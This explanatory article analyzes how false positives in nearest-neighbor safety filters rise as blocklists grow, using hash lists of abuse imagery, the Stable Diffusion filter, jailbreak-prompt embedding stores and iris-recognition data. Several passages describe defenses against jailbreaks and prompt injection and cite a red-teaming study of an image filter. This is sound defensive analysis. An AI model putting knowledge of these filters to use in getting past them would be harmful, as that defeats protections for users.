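# How false positives grow in nearest-neighbor safety filters as the blocklist grows

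## What is a nearest-neighbor safety filter, and why does its blocklist grow?

A nearest-neighbor safety filter compares each new piece of content with a stored collection of known bad content, called the blocklist, and blocks anything close enough to a stored item. The content being checked, which may be an image, a message or a prompt, is called the query. Online platforms use these filters to keep known images of child sexual abuse from being reposted, and AI developers use them to catch prompts that resemble known attacks.

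Suppose a platform checks each uploaded photograph against a blocklist of 1,000 images. The matching is approximate, because the filter has to catch altered copies as well as exact ones, so a harmless photograph has a small chance of matching an unrelated stored image. If that chance is one in a million for each stored image, the chance of a wrongful block is about one in a thousand. If the blocklist then grows to a million images, with the same matching software and settings, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one accidental match rises to about 63 percent, so the filter blocks most harmless uploads.

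Real filters do not usually fail so dramatically, but the same mechanism applies to them. Operators choose a setting when the list is one length, then keep adding entries.

### The decision rule

The filter converts the query into a compact code and finds the stored item whose code is most similar. Let N be the number of stored items and sᵢ the similarity between the query and item i. The filter blocks the query if the largest of the N similarities is at least a fixed threshold, t. Many systems measure distance instead of similarity and block the query if the smallest distance is at or below the threshold.

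Very different fields use the same rule. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) describe it for software that scans images on a user's phone before encryption. In *Half-Moon Cookie*, Zhang, Chakraborti and Reiter (2026) use it to block malicious programs that resemble known malware.

For images, the compact code is usually a perceptual hash, which changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the image. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes one of the simplest methods, average hashing, in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022). The software shrinks the image to 8 by 8 pixels, converts it to grayscale and computes the mean brightness of the 64 pixels. It then writes a 1 for every pixel brighter than the mean and a 0 for every other pixel, which gives a 64-bit hash. The distance between two hashes,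 called the Hamming distance, is the number of positions at which they differ. An operator might decide that two images match if their hashes differ in five positions or fewer.

A cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so two equal hashes almost certainly come from the same file, but the slightest edit prevents a match. A perceptual hash tolerates small edits, but this tolerance also means that unrelated pictures can have similar hashes. The hash depends on a picture's layout of light and dark, not its subject. In Ofcom's example, two similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

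For text, and increasingly for images, the code is an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that a model computes so that similar content gets nearby vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A trained classifier, the main alternative, learns its parameters from labeled examples, then computes one score for each query and compares it with a threshold. Adding an example and retraining may raise the scores of some harmless queries and lower those of others, but each query still faces one decision. A nearest-neighbor filter compares each query with all N items on the blocklist and blocks it if any one is similar enough, so each new item adds another comparison that could block the query. If the threshold stays fixed, a new item can block a query that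 used to pass but cannot unblock one, because it cannot lower the query's highest similarity to the items on the list. Additions can therefore only raise the number of false positives or leave it unchanged.

### Three filters in use

Lists of perceptual hashes are the oldest and largest example. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA, a hash function for finding known child sexual abuse material, in 2009. Meta released its own hash function, PDQ, as open source in 2019. Specialist organizations examine reported images, compute hashes of the illegal ones and send these hashes to platforms, which check uploads against them. Distributing the images themselves would be a crime in many countries, so the list can only be shared as hashes.

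The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a much shorter list. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the filter's design from the source code because the developers had not documented it. The filter computes an embedding of each generated image with CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and texts in one shared space, and measures its cosine similarity to 17 stored embeddings of unsafe concepts. Each concept has its own threshold, and the filter blacks out the image if any similarity exceeds the threshold for that concept. Three more embeddings represent "special care" concepts. When an image is close to one of these, the filter lowers the thresholds for the 17 unsafe concepts.

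This filter stores embeddings of words and phrases, so a single entry covers a whole category of images, including ones nobody has seen before. The list can therefore be short. With 17 entries, a developer can also set every threshold by hand, which would be impossible with several million.

Developers of language-model applications have built the same kind of filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) describes a simple version. The paper starts with 15,237 unsafe prompts from a public dataset, removes duplicates and malformed entries, and keeps a prompt only if at least one of two existing guard models also rates it unsafe. That leaves 13,811 prompts, each stored as an embedding of 1,024 numbers. The filter flags a new prompt as unsafe if its cosine similarity to any stored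 prompt reaches a threshold chosen on separate validation data.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) uses a similar store in the first step of a longer process. Its first tool scores a prompt by its similarity to the three closest known jailbreaks, instead of only the closest one, and flags close matches. A second tool compares the remaining prompts with documented attack strategies. Using three neighbors reduces the effect of one odd entry in the store, but the score still depends on list size, because adding an entry cannot lower the average of the three highest similarities.

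### Why operators like lists, and why the lists grow

The main practical advantage of a blocklist is that it can be fixed quickly. When an analyst finds a new illegal image or attack prompt, adding its code to the list protects every user from then on. A classifier would need new training data, a training run and fresh tests. This difference can decide which filter a small organization chooses. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) studies such filters because universities and small companies that run open models often cannot afford to retrain them. A match also points to a particular stored item, which gives a reviewer somewhere to start.

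Adding an item is easy, so operators do it constantly, and some systems do it automatically. Rebuff's *Self-hardening prompt injection detector*, an early prototype, places hidden marker strings in an application's prompts. If a marker leaks into the output, the attack has worked, and the software can store that attack's embedding to catch similar attacks later.

Lists of illegal images show how large blocklists can become. At the end of 2025, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of such material, was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 service providers, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The British list, run by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*, up from IWF's figure of 2,883,015 a year earlier. StopNCII, a service for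 adults whose intimate images someone has shared or threatens to share without consent, is growing faster. It covered 2 million images in late 2025, 97 percent more than in 2024, according to *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*, an announcement by SWGfL, the British charity behind the service.

In November 2015, a few months after the project began, IWF (2015) announced just under 19,000 hashes, a number similar in scale to the 13,811 jailbreak prompts in the store described above. The IWF list is now about 170 times as long. Jailbreak lists may not grow as much, but a developer who tunes a threshold on a store of ten or twenty thousand prompts should probably not assume that the store will stay that size.

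Little makes the blocklist shrink, because a known image remains illegal wherever it turns up. NCMEC reports that images of one child have been in circulation for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the material it receives. A hash added long ago may still be catching copies today. A web address, however, becomes harmless when the page comes down, so it can be removed from a blocklist. IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists* describes a separate blocklist of web pages. Staff check it every day and remove an address on the day its criminal content disappears. In 2025 that list included 260,699 different addresses over the year but only 6,923 on an average day.

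Pruning the list is also difficult. Ofcom points out that outsiders can rarely check why a hash is on a list when it would be illegal for them to possess the underlying image. An operator who suspects that an old entry causes false positives may no longer have the original image to compare it with. Deleting a valid entry would let known abuse material through, and few organizations would risk that for somewhat fewer false alarms.

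Blocklists also widen in scope. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, maintains a shared database of hashes that covered 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024* (2025). The database began with content from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. GIFCT later added attackers' recordings of their own violence, then attackers' manifestos and links to terrorist content. Member companies contribute the hashes, and seven more joined in 2025, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

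Some of the growth is less serious than it looks. IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains that changing one pixel gives a file a new hash, so slightly edited copies of one picture can take up several entries on the list. Exact matching needs an entry for every version. In a perceptual filter, though, these copies have nearly identical codes, so a harmless image that doesn't match one of them usually won't match the others either. A list of three million hashes may therefore produce about as many accidental matches as a somewhat shorter list of unrelated images.

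### Three error rates

Measuring the effect of list size involves three separate rates. The per-item false match rate, p, is the probability that a harmless query matches a given stored item. The list-level false positive rate is the probability that a harmless query matches at least one of the N stored items. This is the rate users experience. Specialists in face and fingerprint recognition call it the false positive identification rate. The miss rate is the share of queries that fall short of the threshold among those that should match a stored item. A stricter threshold lowers the first two rates but raises the miss rate, so an operator has to judge all three together.

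Fields differ in their terms for this error rate and in whether they define it as an average or a worst case. Zhang and colleagues call it the "false-reject rate" and define it as a worst case, an upper bound that holds for every input that does not belong on the list. The list-level rate defined here is an average over harmless queries, so it depends on what people send. With the same list and threshold, a filter for jailbreak prompts will have a higher rate on a forum for security researchers than on a recipe site.

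An invented example shows how the three rates relate. An operator runs 10,000 harmless queries against a blocklist of 1,000 items, which makes 10 million comparisons. Twenty of those comparisons are matches, so p is two in a million. The matches involve only 18 different queries, because two queries each matched two items, so the list-level false positive rate is 18 in 10,000, or 0.18 percent. Multiplying p by the 1,000 items gives 0.2 percent, which is slightly too high because it counts those two queries twice, although the filter can block each query only once. The operator also submits 500 altered copies of listed items, and 40 get through, so the miss rate is 8 percent.

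## How fast do false positives grow with the number of stored items?

In the simplest case, the list-level false positive rate depends only on the per-item false match rate, p, and the number of stored items, N. This case assumes that every stored item has the same chance p of matching a harmless query, and that the N comparisons are independent, so a match with one item does not change the chance of a match with another. Real lists break both assumptions to some degree, but this case is still the natural starting point.

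### The growth formula

The derivation is short, and Daugman, in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, sets it out for databases of fingerprints, faces and irises. A harmless query fails to match one given item with probability 1 − p. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so the query fails to match all N items with probability (1 − p)^N. Otherwise it matches at least one, which gives:

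list-level false positive rate = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−Np). The false positive rate therefore depends almost entirely on Np, the average number of accidental matches per harmless query. A list a thousand times longer has the same rate only if p is a thousand times smaller.

For a p of one in a million, the formula gives these values:

| Stored items (N) | Average accidental matches per query (Np) | List-level false positive rate |
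|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

While Np is well below 1, the false positive rate is almost equal to Np, so doubling the list nearly doubles the false positives. At 100,000 items, Np is 10 percent and the actual rate is 9.5 percent. At N = 1/p, here a million items, queries average one accidental match each, but the rate is only 63 percent because some queries match two or more items and others match none. As the list grows further, the rate levels off toward 100 percent. A new item raises the rate only if it matches a query that no earlier item matched, and fewer of those remain as the list grows. The millionth item adds about 37 percent as much to the rate as the first one did.

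Any filter that people can tolerate operates in the first part of this curve, where false positives grow in proportion to the list and the growth is easy to overlook. Suppose a platform had used the Internet Watch Foundation's list as it grew from 19,000 hashes to 3.2 million, with unchanged software and an invented p of one in a billion. The filter would have blocked about 19 of every million harmless uploads at the start and would block about 3,200 now.

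The same arithmetic shows how soon an individual user runs into a false positive. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) considers how many tries an impostor needs before a biometric system mistakes them for any one of its N users. The median is about 0.693/(Np) tries if the comparisons are independent. In a safety filter, the impostor corresponds to someone uploading harmless pictures. If p is one in a million and the filter stores 1,000 items, half of such users would have a picture blocked within about 700 uploads. With 100,000 items, half would have one blocked within about seven uploads.

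### Why good pairwise accuracy is not enough

Daugman's own example uses a much weaker matcher. It wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000 (p = 0.001) during verification, which compares a person with one stored record, as when a phone checks its owner's face. If the same system is used for identification, which searches a whole database for the person, a stranger has an 18 percent chance of matching someone in a database of 200 people. The chance rises to 86 percent with 2,000 people and 99.995 percent with 10,000.

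Daugman concludes that a system searching N records must be roughly N times better than a verification system to achieve similar odds against a false match. According to the University of Cambridge's *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, part of that improvement can come from the stricter threshold that every biometric needs when it moves from verification to identification.

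A developer of a safety filter can make the same mistake by testing on pairs. Suppose the developer draws 10,000 random pairs, each with one harmless prompt and one stored attack, and finds that 10 of them match. The filter is 99.9 percent accurate on these pairs, the same as Daugman's verifier, but with a few thousand stored attacks it would block nearly every harmless prompt.

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* applies the formula, which it calls the "binomial model", to face recognition. NIST, the American standards agency, tests commercial face-recognition software. It finds that most search algorithms compare the query with each enrolled face in turn, as the formula assumes, but a significant minority work differently, and some keep the false positive rate constant as the database grows.

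The formula fits less well in a more recent test on text embeddings. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) studies memory stores in which software recalls a stored text when it is similar enough to the current cue. The researchers tuned a cosine-similarity threshold to give 5 percent false alarms with 8 stored items, then kept it fixed as the store grew. With 2,048 items, the false alarm rate was 87 percent. Starting from the same 5 percent, the formula predicts a rate above 99.99 percent. The store grew 256-fold, but false alarms rose only as much as the formula would predict for a 40-fold increase. Dependence between comparisons or unequal match rates could explain the gap. Even with this slower growth, the threshold that worked for 8 items was useless at 2,048, which is still a small store.

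### What match rate can a list of N items afford?

Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem, or multiple testing. *Lecture 23*, a set of Carnegie Mellon University course notes (Balakrishnan, 2019), gives the standard example. If a researcher runs 1,000 tests for effects that do not exist, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, an average of 50 tests will produce false alarms. The probability of at least one false alarm in the whole set is called the family-wise error rate.

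When a nearest-neighbor filter compares a query with a stored item, it tests the hypothesis that the two are unrelated, and a match rejects that hypothesis. For a harmless query, all N hypotheses, one for each stored item, are true, so the family-wise error rate equals the list-level false positive rate. Operators can therefore use the standard corrections for multiple testing, which set the error rate for each test based on an acceptable family-wise rate.

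The most useful of these rests on the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For a filter, that sum is Np. It can overestimate the false positive rate, as in the earlier example where two queries each matched two items, but it cannot underestimate it, because it counts every blocked query at least once.

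This argument doesn't assume independence, and it works even when match rates differ, because an operator can add up the items' rates or multiply their average by N. For equal rates, *Accuracy Limits* also gives a lower bound, so without independence the list-level rate can lie anywhere between p and Np. It is p if all the items match exactly the same queries, as copies of one image would, and Np if no query matches more than one item. When Np is small, the independence formula gives a rate close to the worst case, Np. For example, with p at one in a million and 1,000 items, the limits are one in a million and one in a thousand, and the formula gives just under one in a thousand.

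Let α be the highest list-level false positive rate that the operator will accept. The Bonferroni correction sets Np equal to α and solves for p:

p = α/N

The Šidák correction does the same with the exact formula for independent comparisons:

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

With a million stored items and a target of 5 percent, Bonferroni gives a per-item rate of one in 20 million and Šidák one in 19.5 million. With a target of 0.1 percent, both give about one in a billion and differ by only one part in 2,000. A filter operator has little reason to prefer Šidák, because the gain is so small and Balakrishnan regards its independence assumption as unrealistic in many uses. When stored items tend to match the same queries, Bonferroni makes p smaller than necessary, so the filter misses more of the content it should catch.

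Bonferroni also gives the longest list a matcher can use while meeting a target false-positive rate α, which is N = α/p. A matcher with a p of one in a million and a target of 0.1 percent can use a list of 1,000 items. NCMEC's 12.1 million hashes would require a p of about one in 12 billion for the same target.

Holm's procedure is a refinement of Bonferroni that never rejects fewer hypotheses and sometimes rejects more. It tests the strongest result against α/N and, only if that result passes, tests the next one against a looser limit. This helps a geneticist who wants to know which of 10,000 genes matter, but it doesn't help a filter. A filter blocks the query as soon as one item matches, so the first and strictest test alone determines whether the query is blocked.

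### Comparing a list with itself

Checking one query against N stored items takes N comparisons, but comparing every item in a collection with every other item, for example to find duplicates, takes N(N − 1)/2. *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives* (Laurent, Burgers and colleagues, 2026) gives both counts for police DNA databases. The first applies when an analyst searches for one crime-scene profile, and the second when the analyst searches the database against itself. In either case, the expected number of false matches is the number of comparisons multiplied by the false match rate per comparison.

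The second count leads to the birthday problem. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs and each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of matching. You would need 253 other people before one of them was more likely than not to share your birthday, because each person adds only one pair that includes you.

Daugman, in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, derives the general version. The probability that no pair matches is (1 − p)^(N(N − 1)/2), and this falls below one half when N reaches about the square root of 1.386/p. A single query reaches the same odds when N is about 0.693/p. The gap between them widens quickly as the matcher improves:

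| Per-item false match rate (p) | Items at which one harmless query probably matches something | Items at which some pair in the list probably matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 38 |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 | 1,177 |
| 1 in a billion | 693 million | 37,229 |
| 1 in a trillion | 693 billion | 1.2 million |

For a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, *Accuracy Limits* gives about 100 as the number of people at which there is an even chance that some pair will falsely match. However, its own formula gives 1,177, which agrees with Daugman.

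Confusing the two counts has caused trouble in court. Forensic laboratories compare DNA at a fixed set of positions, called loci. The Los Angeles Times (2008) reported that a search of Arizona's database of about 65,000 profiles found 122 pairs that matched at nine of the 13 loci, many more than people expected. A prosecutor in a California case had put the odds of a coincidental nine-locus match at 1 in 108 trillion. But 65,000 profiles form about 2.1 billion pairs, so roughly one comparison in 17 million produced a match. At that rate, a new profile from an unrelated person would have about a 0.4 percent chance of a nine-locus match somewhere in the database. In *Solving the Arizona search problem by imputation*, Lappo and Rosenberg (2024) point out that whether two profiles in a database match each other is a fundamentally different problem from whether one of them matches the profile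 at hand.

### A worked case: India's identity database

Aadhaar, India's national identity program, had the harder problem of comparing, over time, a whole population with itself. To give each resident only one number, the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) compared every newcomer's fingerprints and irises with those of everybody already enrolled.

Nadhamuni's *Measurement of Very Large Scale Biometric Systems* reports a test that UIDAI ran when the database held 84 million people. Of 4 million searches for people who were not enrolled, 2,309 produced a false match, or about 0.057 percent. In *Biometric identification*, Hans Varghese Mathews of the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore used this result to solve the growth formula for p and got about one in 145 billion. Mathews then projected about 4.9 million false matches for enrollment up to 1.2 billion people. The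 first 100 million people would produce 34,180 of them. The last 100 million would produce 780,382, almost 23 times as many, because each person would be compared against a much longer list.

In *Erring on Aadhaar* (2016), a rebuttal to a journal article by Mathews, UIDAI rejected this kind of projection, alleging "serious mathematical errors and operational omissions" and calling the problem non-existent. Nadhamuni had also concluded that the system could keep false positives low over a wide range of database sizes. Mathews extrapolated from one measurement and held p fixed for more than a billion further enrollments, but an agency can change p by retuning its matching software. A mistaken match also doesn't necessarily mean that a person was refused a number, since staff could examine the records first. The projection is better evidence of how the reviewing work grows at a fixed p than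 of how many people UIDAI turned away.

At that p, a newcomer checked for duplicates against the full database of 1.2 billion would have a 0.8 percent chance of a false match. The average over the whole enrollment is only 0.4 percent, because early applicants were checked against shorter lists. These rates look manageable per person, but the agency has to resolve every false match among all 1.2 billion people, and that total grows with the square of the database size.

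The same applies to an operator who merges near-duplicates in a blocklist. With a million unrelated entries and a p of one in a billion, a harmless upload has a 0.1 percent chance of being blocked. Comparing every entry with every other at the same threshold involves about 500 billion pairs and produces about 500 false matches. If the software deletes one entry from each matched pair, the filter loses roughly 500 valid entries. At 10 million entries, the chance of blocking a harmless upload rises tenfold, to 1 percent, but the number of false matches rises a hundredfold, to 50,000.

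## How far must the threshold move, and what does that cost in misses?

To hold the list-level false positive rate steady as a blocklist grows, an operator usually sets a stricter threshold. This lowers the per-item false match rate, p, but also raises the miss rate. The size of that rise depends on how quickly harmless inputs become rarer as similarity scores increase, and on how far above them the true matches score.

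### The highest of N scores

A harmless query passes only if the highest of its N similarity scores stays below the threshold. Let F(t) be the probability that a single harmless comparison scores below t. If the comparisons are independent, all N scores fall below t with probability F(t)^N, which is the cumulative distribution of the highest score. The highest score tends to rise as N grows, even though each comparison is no more likely to score high.

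Iris recognition provides a small example. The software turns each iris into an IrisCode of 2,048 bits and measures the distance between two codes as the fraction of compared bits that differ. People tilt their heads, so the software compares the codes at seven relative rotations and keeps the closest match. Daugman (2005), in *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons*, found that unrelated irises differed in 49.9 percent of their bits on average at a single rotation, but only 45.6 percent at the best of seven. The formula for the best of seven independent comparisons fitted the measured distances closely. A blocklist has the same effect on a larger scale, with thousands or millions of stored items in place of seven rotations.

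To hold the false positive rate at α, the operator needs F(t)^N to equal 1 − α. That gives:

F(t) = (1 − α)^(1/N) ≈ 1 − α/N

The threshold is therefore the score that only a fraction α/N of harmless comparisons reach, which is the 1 − α/N quantile of single-comparison scores. This is the Bonferroni correction expressed as a score.

### A worked example with normal scores

Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution and are measured in standard deviations above their average. If the operator wants a list-level false positive rate of 0.1 percent with 1,000 stored items, p must be one in a million, which puts the threshold at 4.75. With a million items, p must be one in a billion, and the threshold rises to 6.00.

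Suppose also that true matches, meaning altered copies compared with their originals, average 7 with a standard deviation of 1. The miss rate is then the share of true matches that score below the threshold:

| Stored items (N) | Required p | Threshold | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 4.75 | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 5.61 | 8.3% |
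| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 16% |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 6.36 | 26% |

If the operator leaves the threshold at 4.75 while the list grows to a million items, the miss rate stays at 1.2 percent, but the filter blocks 63 percent of harmless queries. The median harmless query's highest score rises from about 3.2 with 1,000 items to about 4.8 with a million, which is above the threshold.

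Each tenfold growth in the blocklist moves the threshold slightly less than the one before, because the normal distribution falls more steeply further out. But each step raises the miss rate by more, from about 2 percentage points for the first to about 10 for the last, because the threshold is moving into the range where most true matches lie. Raising the threshold by 0.1 adds about 0.4 points to the miss rate at 4.75 and about 2.5 points at 6.00.

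The distance between the scores of harmless inputs and true matches matters just as much. If true matches scored 10 on average instead of 7, the operator could expand the list to a million items with a threshold of 6.00 and miss only about 0.003 percent of true matches.

### How the shape of the tail changes the cost

Similarity scores are not always normal, and the threshold depends on the far end of their distribution, called the tail. Extreme-value statistics describes what can happen there. As lecture slides from the University of Washington's *CSE 427 Computational Biology Autumn 2021* explain, the sum of many independent random values is approximately normal, while their maximum approximately follows one of only three kinds of distribution. Which kind applies depends on the tail of the individual values:

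| Family | Tail of the individual scores | Distribution of the rescaled maximum | How the typical maximum changes with N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Falls faster than any power law, as normal and exponential tails do | exp(−e^(−x)) | Rises like log N for exponential scores and roughly like √(2 log N) for normal ones |
| Fréchet | Falls as a power law, t^(−a) | exp(−x^(−a)), for x > 0 | Rises like N^(1/a) |
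| Weibull | Ends at an upper limit, thinning out as a power a of the remaining gap | exp(−(−x)^a), for x < 0 | Approaches the limit, with a gap that shrinks like N^(−1/a) |

To see what this means for misses, take four filters that perform identically with 1,000 items. Each has a threshold of 4.75, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and a miss rate of 1.2 percent, and in each the true matches average 7 as before. They differ only in how harmless scores thin out beyond 4.75. If the list grows to a million items, each filter has to make accidental matches a thousand times rarer:

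| Tail beyond 4.75 | Threshold for a million items | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit at 5.5, a = 3 (Weibull) | 5.43 | 6% |
| Normal (Gumbel) | 6.00 | 16% |
| Exponential (Gumbel) | 7.13 | 55% |
| Power law, a = 10 (Fréchet) | 9.48 | 99% |

With the exponential tail, each tenfold cut in p requires raising the threshold by 0.79. With the power law, a thousandfold cut requires multiplying the threshold by 1000^(1/10), or about 2, which puts it above nearly all true matches. With the upper limit, the operator only has to shrink the gap between the threshold and 5.5 to a tenth of its size.

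A developer who tested these filters only at their threshold for 1,000 items could not tell them apart. Few developers can run the billions of comparisons needed to observe a one-in-a-billion match, so most have to extrapolate from a smaller test. The limiting family matters because extrapolation gives very different results for the four tails.

Real similarity measures are bounded (cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, and Hamming distance cannot fall below 0), so a power-law tail cannot continue forever. The bound helps only if the scores of harmless queries stop before the range of true matches. Hard negatives, which are harmless queries that closely resemble blocked content, can fill that range and make the tail behave like a heavy one over all the thresholds an operator would consider.

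### Iris recognition, a case with a very steep tail

Iris recognition is the best-documented case in which moving the threshold adds few misses. When the software compares codes from two different eyes, each pair of bits is as likely to agree as to disagree, like a coin toss. Neighboring bits are correlated, so Daugman estimates that the 2,048 bits are equivalent to about 245 independent tosses. Even so, the chance of fewer than 30 percent heads in 245 tosses is below one in a billion.

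The University of Cambridge publishes false match rates for different thresholds. Each rate limits how large a database can grow before the list-level false positive rate passes 0.1 percent:

| Share of bits allowed to differ | Chance of a false match per comparison | Largest database at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1 in 4 million | 4,000 irises |
| 0.32 | 1 in 26 million | 26,000 irises |
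| 0.31 | 1 in 185 million | 185,000 irises |
| 0.30 | 1 in 1.5 billion | 1.5 million irises |
| 0.29 | 1 in 13 billion | 13 million irises |

Lowering the threshold from 0.33 to 0.29 cuts the false match rate by a factor of 3,250. On these figures, a database ten times as large needs a threshold only about 0.011 lower to keep false matches from increasing.

Daugman, in *Probing the Uniqueness and Randomness of IrisCodes*, gives a rule for adjusting the threshold. The operator multiplies the size of the database by the number of searches in a given period, then looks up the threshold at which that many comparisons carry an acceptable risk. The example behind the paper is the border system of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which compared arriving travelers with a watchlist of about 632,500 irises. With some 6,000 travelers a day and both eyes checked, the system made about 7.2 billion comparisons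 daily. The false match rates that Daugman measured on the UAE database imply the following:

| Threshold | Measured false match rate | Expected false matches at 7.2 billion comparisons a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.302 | 1 in 8 million | 900 a day |
| 0.282 | 1 in 284 million | 25 a day |
| 0.272 | 1 in 13 billion | About one every two days |
| 0.262 | 1 in 200 billion | About one every four weeks |

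Daugman's rule includes the number of searches, so it can lead to a stricter threshold than a target rate per query would. In the normal example above, with a million stored items and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, a platform that receives 10 million harmless uploads a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them. To get down to 100 a day, it would need a p of one in 100 billion and a threshold of 6.71, and it would miss 38 percent of true matches.

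### How far can the measured tail be trusted?

The UAE rates come from comparing every iris in the database with every other, a total of 200,027,808,750 pairs from people of 152 nationalities. Very few matching systems have had false match rates measured this low. The rate fell from 1 in a million at a threshold of 0.317 to 1 in 200 billion at 0.262, or about tenfold for each 0.01 reduction in the threshold. That slope agrees well with the University of Cambridge's table.

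The table's false match rates differ from those measured on the UAE data. The table gives 1 in 13 billion at a threshold of 0.29, but the UAE data reached that rate only at 0.272. At 0.292, the measured rate was 1 in 40 million. An operator who used the table's threshold of 0.29 on this database would have had more than a hundred times as many false matches as expected.

A later test came much closer to the theory. According to Daugman, NIST compared 3.9 million iris images with 315,000 images from a separate, distant population, making 1.2 trillion comparisons. The false match rate was 1 in 2 billion at a threshold of 0.30 and 1 in 40 billion at 0.28, each within a factor of about two of the prediction. It is unclear why the UAE's rates were higher. In *Searching for doppelgängers*, Daugman and Downing could not check the original images and were not certain how well the border system had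 avoided enrollment errors. The two databases had similar slopes but very different error rates at the same threshold, so an operator should measure the rate on its own data before relying on a published table.

The evidence is also thin at the strictest thresholds. The lowest rate the study observed, 1 in 200 billion, rests on a single pair out of 200 billion. For stricter thresholds, Daugman extended the fitted curve and predicted a rate of 1 in 5 million billion at 0.22. The 2005 report recommended this threshold for comparing all 60 million people in the United Kingdom with one another, which takes 1.8 million billion comparisons. At the predicted rate, the expected number of false matches is about 0.36, so there is about a 30 percent chance of at least one. That estimate depends on a rate 25,000 times lower than any the study observed.

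The quantile rule also assumes that every query's scores have the same tail. This is nearly true for irises, so a single threshold treats almost everyone similarly. Daugman and Downing computed separate score distributions for about 250,000 irises. At a deliberately loose threshold of 0.37, the false match rate was more than twice the overall rate for 12 percent of irises, and more than ten times the overall rate for only 0.0036 percent.

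### Do false matches accumulate?

At a fixed threshold, the chance of a false match grows almost in proportion to the size of the database, according to Daugman's papers on iris recognition. His software tightens its threshold as the database grows, according to the University of Cambridge's page on the subject. The page's title states that false match probability "does not accumulate" in large database searches, which is true only of systems that make this adjustment. The often-cited false match rate of one in a million already includes the adjustment, so multiplying it by the size of the database is an error, and a common one according to the page.

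Quinn, Grother and Matey (2018), in *IREX IX Part One*, tested this independently for NIST, using iris software from 13 developers. They set each program's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1 percent with 10,000 people enrolled, then increased the database to 160,000 people without changing the threshold. For most programs, the sixteenfold growth multiplied false positives by 5 to 20. Miss rates hardly changed. The clearest exceptions were the programs from the developer Aware, whose false positives tended to fall. Quinn and colleagues suggest Aware's software may adjust its scores to the size of the database.

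They also measured miss rates with the false positive rate held at 0.1 percent for both database sizes:

| Program | Miss rate, 10,000 people | Miss rate, 160,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroTechnology 5 | 0.73% | 0.81% |
| IrisID 4 | 2.64% | 3.71% |
| FotoNation 5 | 5.96% | 9.38% |
| Unique Biometrics 2 | 11.02% | 15.01% |

All four programs searched the same collection of images, but its growth raised the miss rate by less than 0.1 percentage points for one program and by 4 points for another. The small increase therefore depends on good matching software as well as on irises.

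For the best programs, misses rise slowly as the threshold tightens because few true matches lie near it. Most same-eye pairs match easily, and most failures come from images so poor that they would fail at almost any setting, for example because the person blinked or moved. In its current iris test, IREX 10, NIST finds that discarding the worst 1 percent of searches by image quality can remove almost 20 percent of misses. Daugman (2012) explains in *Iris Recognition* that, on a graph of one error rate against the other, the slope at any threshold is the ratio of the two score densities there. If true matches are scarce near the threshold, the curve is nearly flat, and the operator can cut false matches sharply with few extra misses. In a later paper, Daugman says that, in NIST's results, false matches can fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 before misses double.

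This advantage depends on image quality. In data from Daugman's 2005 report, same-eye distances averaged 0.019 with a good camera and 0.110 with a poorer one, while distances between different eyes were almost identical for the two cameras. If the same-eye distances were normally distributed, tightening the threshold from 0.33 to 0.22 would raise the poorer camera's miss rate from about 0.04 percent to about 4.5 percent, while the good camera's would stay close to zero. *Probing the Uniqueness and Randomness of IrisCodes* predicted a miss rate below 1 percent at the 0.22 threshold with good cameras and cooperative subjects. A year later, Daugman (2007) was more cautious, writing in *New Methods in Iris Recognition* that systems would have to become more tolerant of difficult images to achieve this.

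Figures NIST published in May 2026 show how quickly the advantage can disappear. They cover one program searching a database of 500,000 people. When the program used both eyes, cutting the false positive rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, as a tenfold larger list would require, raised misses from 0.51 to 0.61 percent. With one eye, the same cut raised misses from 1.2 to 11.3 percent. NIST does not explain the jump, but a heavy tail of unusually similar single-eye pairs could produce it.

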